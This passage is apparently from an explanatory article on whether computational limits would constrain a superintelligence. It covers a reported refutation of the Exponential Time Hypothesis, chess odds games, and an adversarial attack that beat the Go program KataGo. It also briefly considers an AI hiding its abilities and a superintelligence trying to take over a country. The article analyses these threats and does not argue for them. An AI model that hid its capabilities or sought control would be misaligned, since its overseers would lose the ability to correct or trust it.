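Some had doubted the assumption, including the MIT computer scientist Ryan Williams, a longtime public sceptic who told The Standard he felt "vindicated" (*Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). But many researchers had treated the hypothesis as safe to build on, and its failure quickly reopened some questions. One concerned *Cluster Editing*, the problem of adding or removing at most k links to turn a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. Two researchers had conjectured that a method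 existed whose running time grew more slowly than exponentially in k. Others had shown that this was impossible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) has now proved that such a method exists.

Most of the results that relied on the hypothesis need only small changes. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a weaker assumption from 1990, the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*. It holds that no method can solve every problem of this general type in 2^(L^0.99) steps, where L is the length of the problem, or with any other power of L below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because the exponent in their running time eventually exceeds n^0.99. But this assumption is also unproven, and they discuss what researchers could use if it fails too.

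| Claim | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No method plays chess perfectly on boards of every size in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the size | Proved, for chess without the fifty-move rule |
| No such method exists for 3-SAT | Assumed; equivalent to P ≠ NP |
| The Satisfiability Hypothesis | Assumed |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted in October 2026 |

Only a proved limit can establish that a superintelligence would fail at a task. An assumed limit is based on people having tried and failed to get past it, which is weaker evidence about a mind that might be much better at finding methods. For example, nobody has proved that there is no shortcut for breaking the ciphers in everyday use, so the energy calculation doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence couldn't break them.

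### Does the refutation make any real computation faster?

The new algorithms have no practical use yet. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method is faster than the best older ones. For problems with as many conditions as statements, the original version becomes faster at about 2^33,858 conditions. Majdoddin's improvements reduce this to about 2^420, or 10^126. Nobody could write down a problem that large, because the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

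The threshold is so high because the advantage grows extremely slowly. The exponent is proportional to m ÷ √(log m), where m is the number of conditions, so halving the exponent relative to m requires four times as many digits in m. Majdoddin also proved that a broad class of similar algorithms can't beat the best older methods on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6,000 statements. A practical improvement would therefore need a different kind of algorithm.

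Impagliazzo told The Standard that the result was not a security threat and would have no immediate consequences for almost anyone. But he expects improvements to follow, as they usually do after a first breakthrough, and thinks future extensions might require stronger encryption.

### Hard in the worst case, easy in most cases

Most limits in complexity theory concern the *worst case*, the hardest problem of a given size. A method that solves nearly every problem instantly but takes a billion years on one in a million counts as slow. Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* quotes Williams as saying that people solve problems like 3-SAT "all the time in practice", for example to check that computer hardware or software works correctly. But lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, mention practical cases in which the usual programs take exponential time.

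The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places, has the same kind of worst case. Yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits, but their method ruled out nearly all of them without checking each one. For a delivery company, a route 1% longer than the shortest would usually be good enough.

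Some people argue that computational complexity will keep AI close to human ability. If a problem with n statements takes 2^n steps, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more statements in the same time. A huge advantage in computing power would then produce only a small advantage in results. The writer Gwern replies that this argument fails if any one of several conditions holds. A problem may be easier in practice than in its worst case. An AI may be able to use far more resources than people. Small advantages on individual tasks can also have large effects on the outcome and build up over time. In chess, for example, seeing two moves further ahead than an opponent can be enough to win nearly every game.

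### When a weaker player wins

A stronger player can lose from a bad enough starting position. Chess has a tradition of *odds* games, in which the stronger player starts without some of their pieces. The engine Komodo has played at odds against grandmasters it would have beaten easily from the normal position. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura played four games against it with small advantages, such as an extra pawn or some free moves at the start, and drew three and lost one. In 2020 David Smerdon played six games in which Komodo started without a knight, and won the match 5–1.

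The handicap needed to beat an engine can change. Developers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. But better play can't make up for every handicap. An engine with only its king left can't win, because a king alone can't give checkmate.

There is no agreed way to measure advantages in the real world, unlike a handicap in chess, which anyone can measure by counting the missing pieces. People start with nearly all the land, factories and legal authority, which looks like a very large advantage over a new AI. How long they would keep that advantage depends partly on whether they keep giving AI systems control of those things.

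People have also beaten a superhuman program from an equal position. Researchers trained a second program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat it. The attack leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it treats as safe until it is too late to save them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games in 2023 without a computer's help during play.

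KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from such games. In 2024 researchers tested this defence and two others: repeatedly training a program against new attackers, and using a different kind of neural network. The two defences based on extra training stopped the original attack, but the different network remained vulnerable to it. Newly trained attackers beat all three programs in most games. Later programs may be harder to beat.

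These wins show that a program can be far better than people in almost every game and still have a weakness they can exploit. A superintelligence might have such weaknesses too. But Pelrine's team could practise against an unchanging copy of KataGo as often as they liked. People might not get that practice against an AI that kept learning, hid its abilities or needed to win only once.

### Could people point out a better plan?

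Arbital describes a standard for actions that allows for failure. An agent has *instrumental efficiency* relative to people if no human can think of a plan that would achieve the agent's goals better than the one it chooses. In symbols, suppose U measures how well an outcome fits the agent's goals, and people can see two plans, π₀ and π₁, for which

E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁]

E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. An efficient agent would then be very unlikely to choose π₀. It might not choose π₁ either, because it could know of a plan better than both.

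This standard doesn't require the agent to succeed. If an efficient agent had to play chess without a queen against a grandmaster, it might lose nearly every game, but no spectator's advice could improve its chances.

By this standard, KataGo was not efficient, since a person who knew about the attack could have shown how to save its stones. Ordinary chess engines may not be efficient in odds games either, because they choose moves as if the opponent will always reply with the best move. An engine that is a knight down may accept exchanges that simplify the position, whereas a human coach would recommend keeping the game complicated and hoping for mistakes. The specially trained versions of Leela do better because they learned to play for such mistakes.

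Instrumental efficiency helps us judge stories in which an AI fails through an obvious mistake. If someone predicts that a superintelligence will try to take over a country with a plan that any general could see would fail, the prediction is probably wrong, because the AI could see that too. The prediction could still be right if the general had information the AI lacked, or if the AI, like KataGo, were superhuman in most situations but not in that one.

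### "Bounded" does not mean "small"

In Arbital's entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence would have limits, but warns that this alone is no reason for comfort. A supernova's heat is also finite, but an ordinary flame-retardant suit wouldn't protect anyone from it. A limit protects people only if it lies below the level at which an AI becomes dangerous, and the limits from physics are mostly far above that level. For instance, Landauer's principle would allow a computer using 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

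These limits are also too general to show much about what a superintelligence could achieve. *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that it is hard to tell from its list whether particular feats are possible, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain, or restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity.

Returning the air to its pre-industrial state would mean removing about 1.1 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Physics sets the minimum energy for separating a tonne of it from the air at 0.44 billion joules, so the total is at least 5 × 10^20 joules, or about four to five years of the world's electricity. Real machines need at least ten times as much, and the oceans would release more carbon dioxide as the level in the air fell. The project would be enormous but physically possible. Even so, melted ice sheets would take thousands of years to grow back, and some extinct species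 left no DNA from which to recreate them.

Nobody can make a similar calculation for ageing. No known law of physics makes ageing inevitable, since a living body takes in energy that it can use to repair itself. Hydras, which are small freshwater animals, show almost no sign of ageing in the laboratory. But that doesn't prove a treatment could prevent ageing in humans, because the human body is far more complicated and the treatment would have to preserve the memories in the brain.

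Even if a superintelligence designed such a treatment in an afternoon, finding out whether it worked might take a long time. Insilico Medicine reports that rentosertib lowered patients' "biological age" on six ageing clocks, which are formulas that estimate age from measurements of the body. Researchers would have to follow patients for years to learn whether a lower reading means a longer life. If the treatment were meant to give 60-year-olds another 60 years, it would take six decades to fully confirm that it did.
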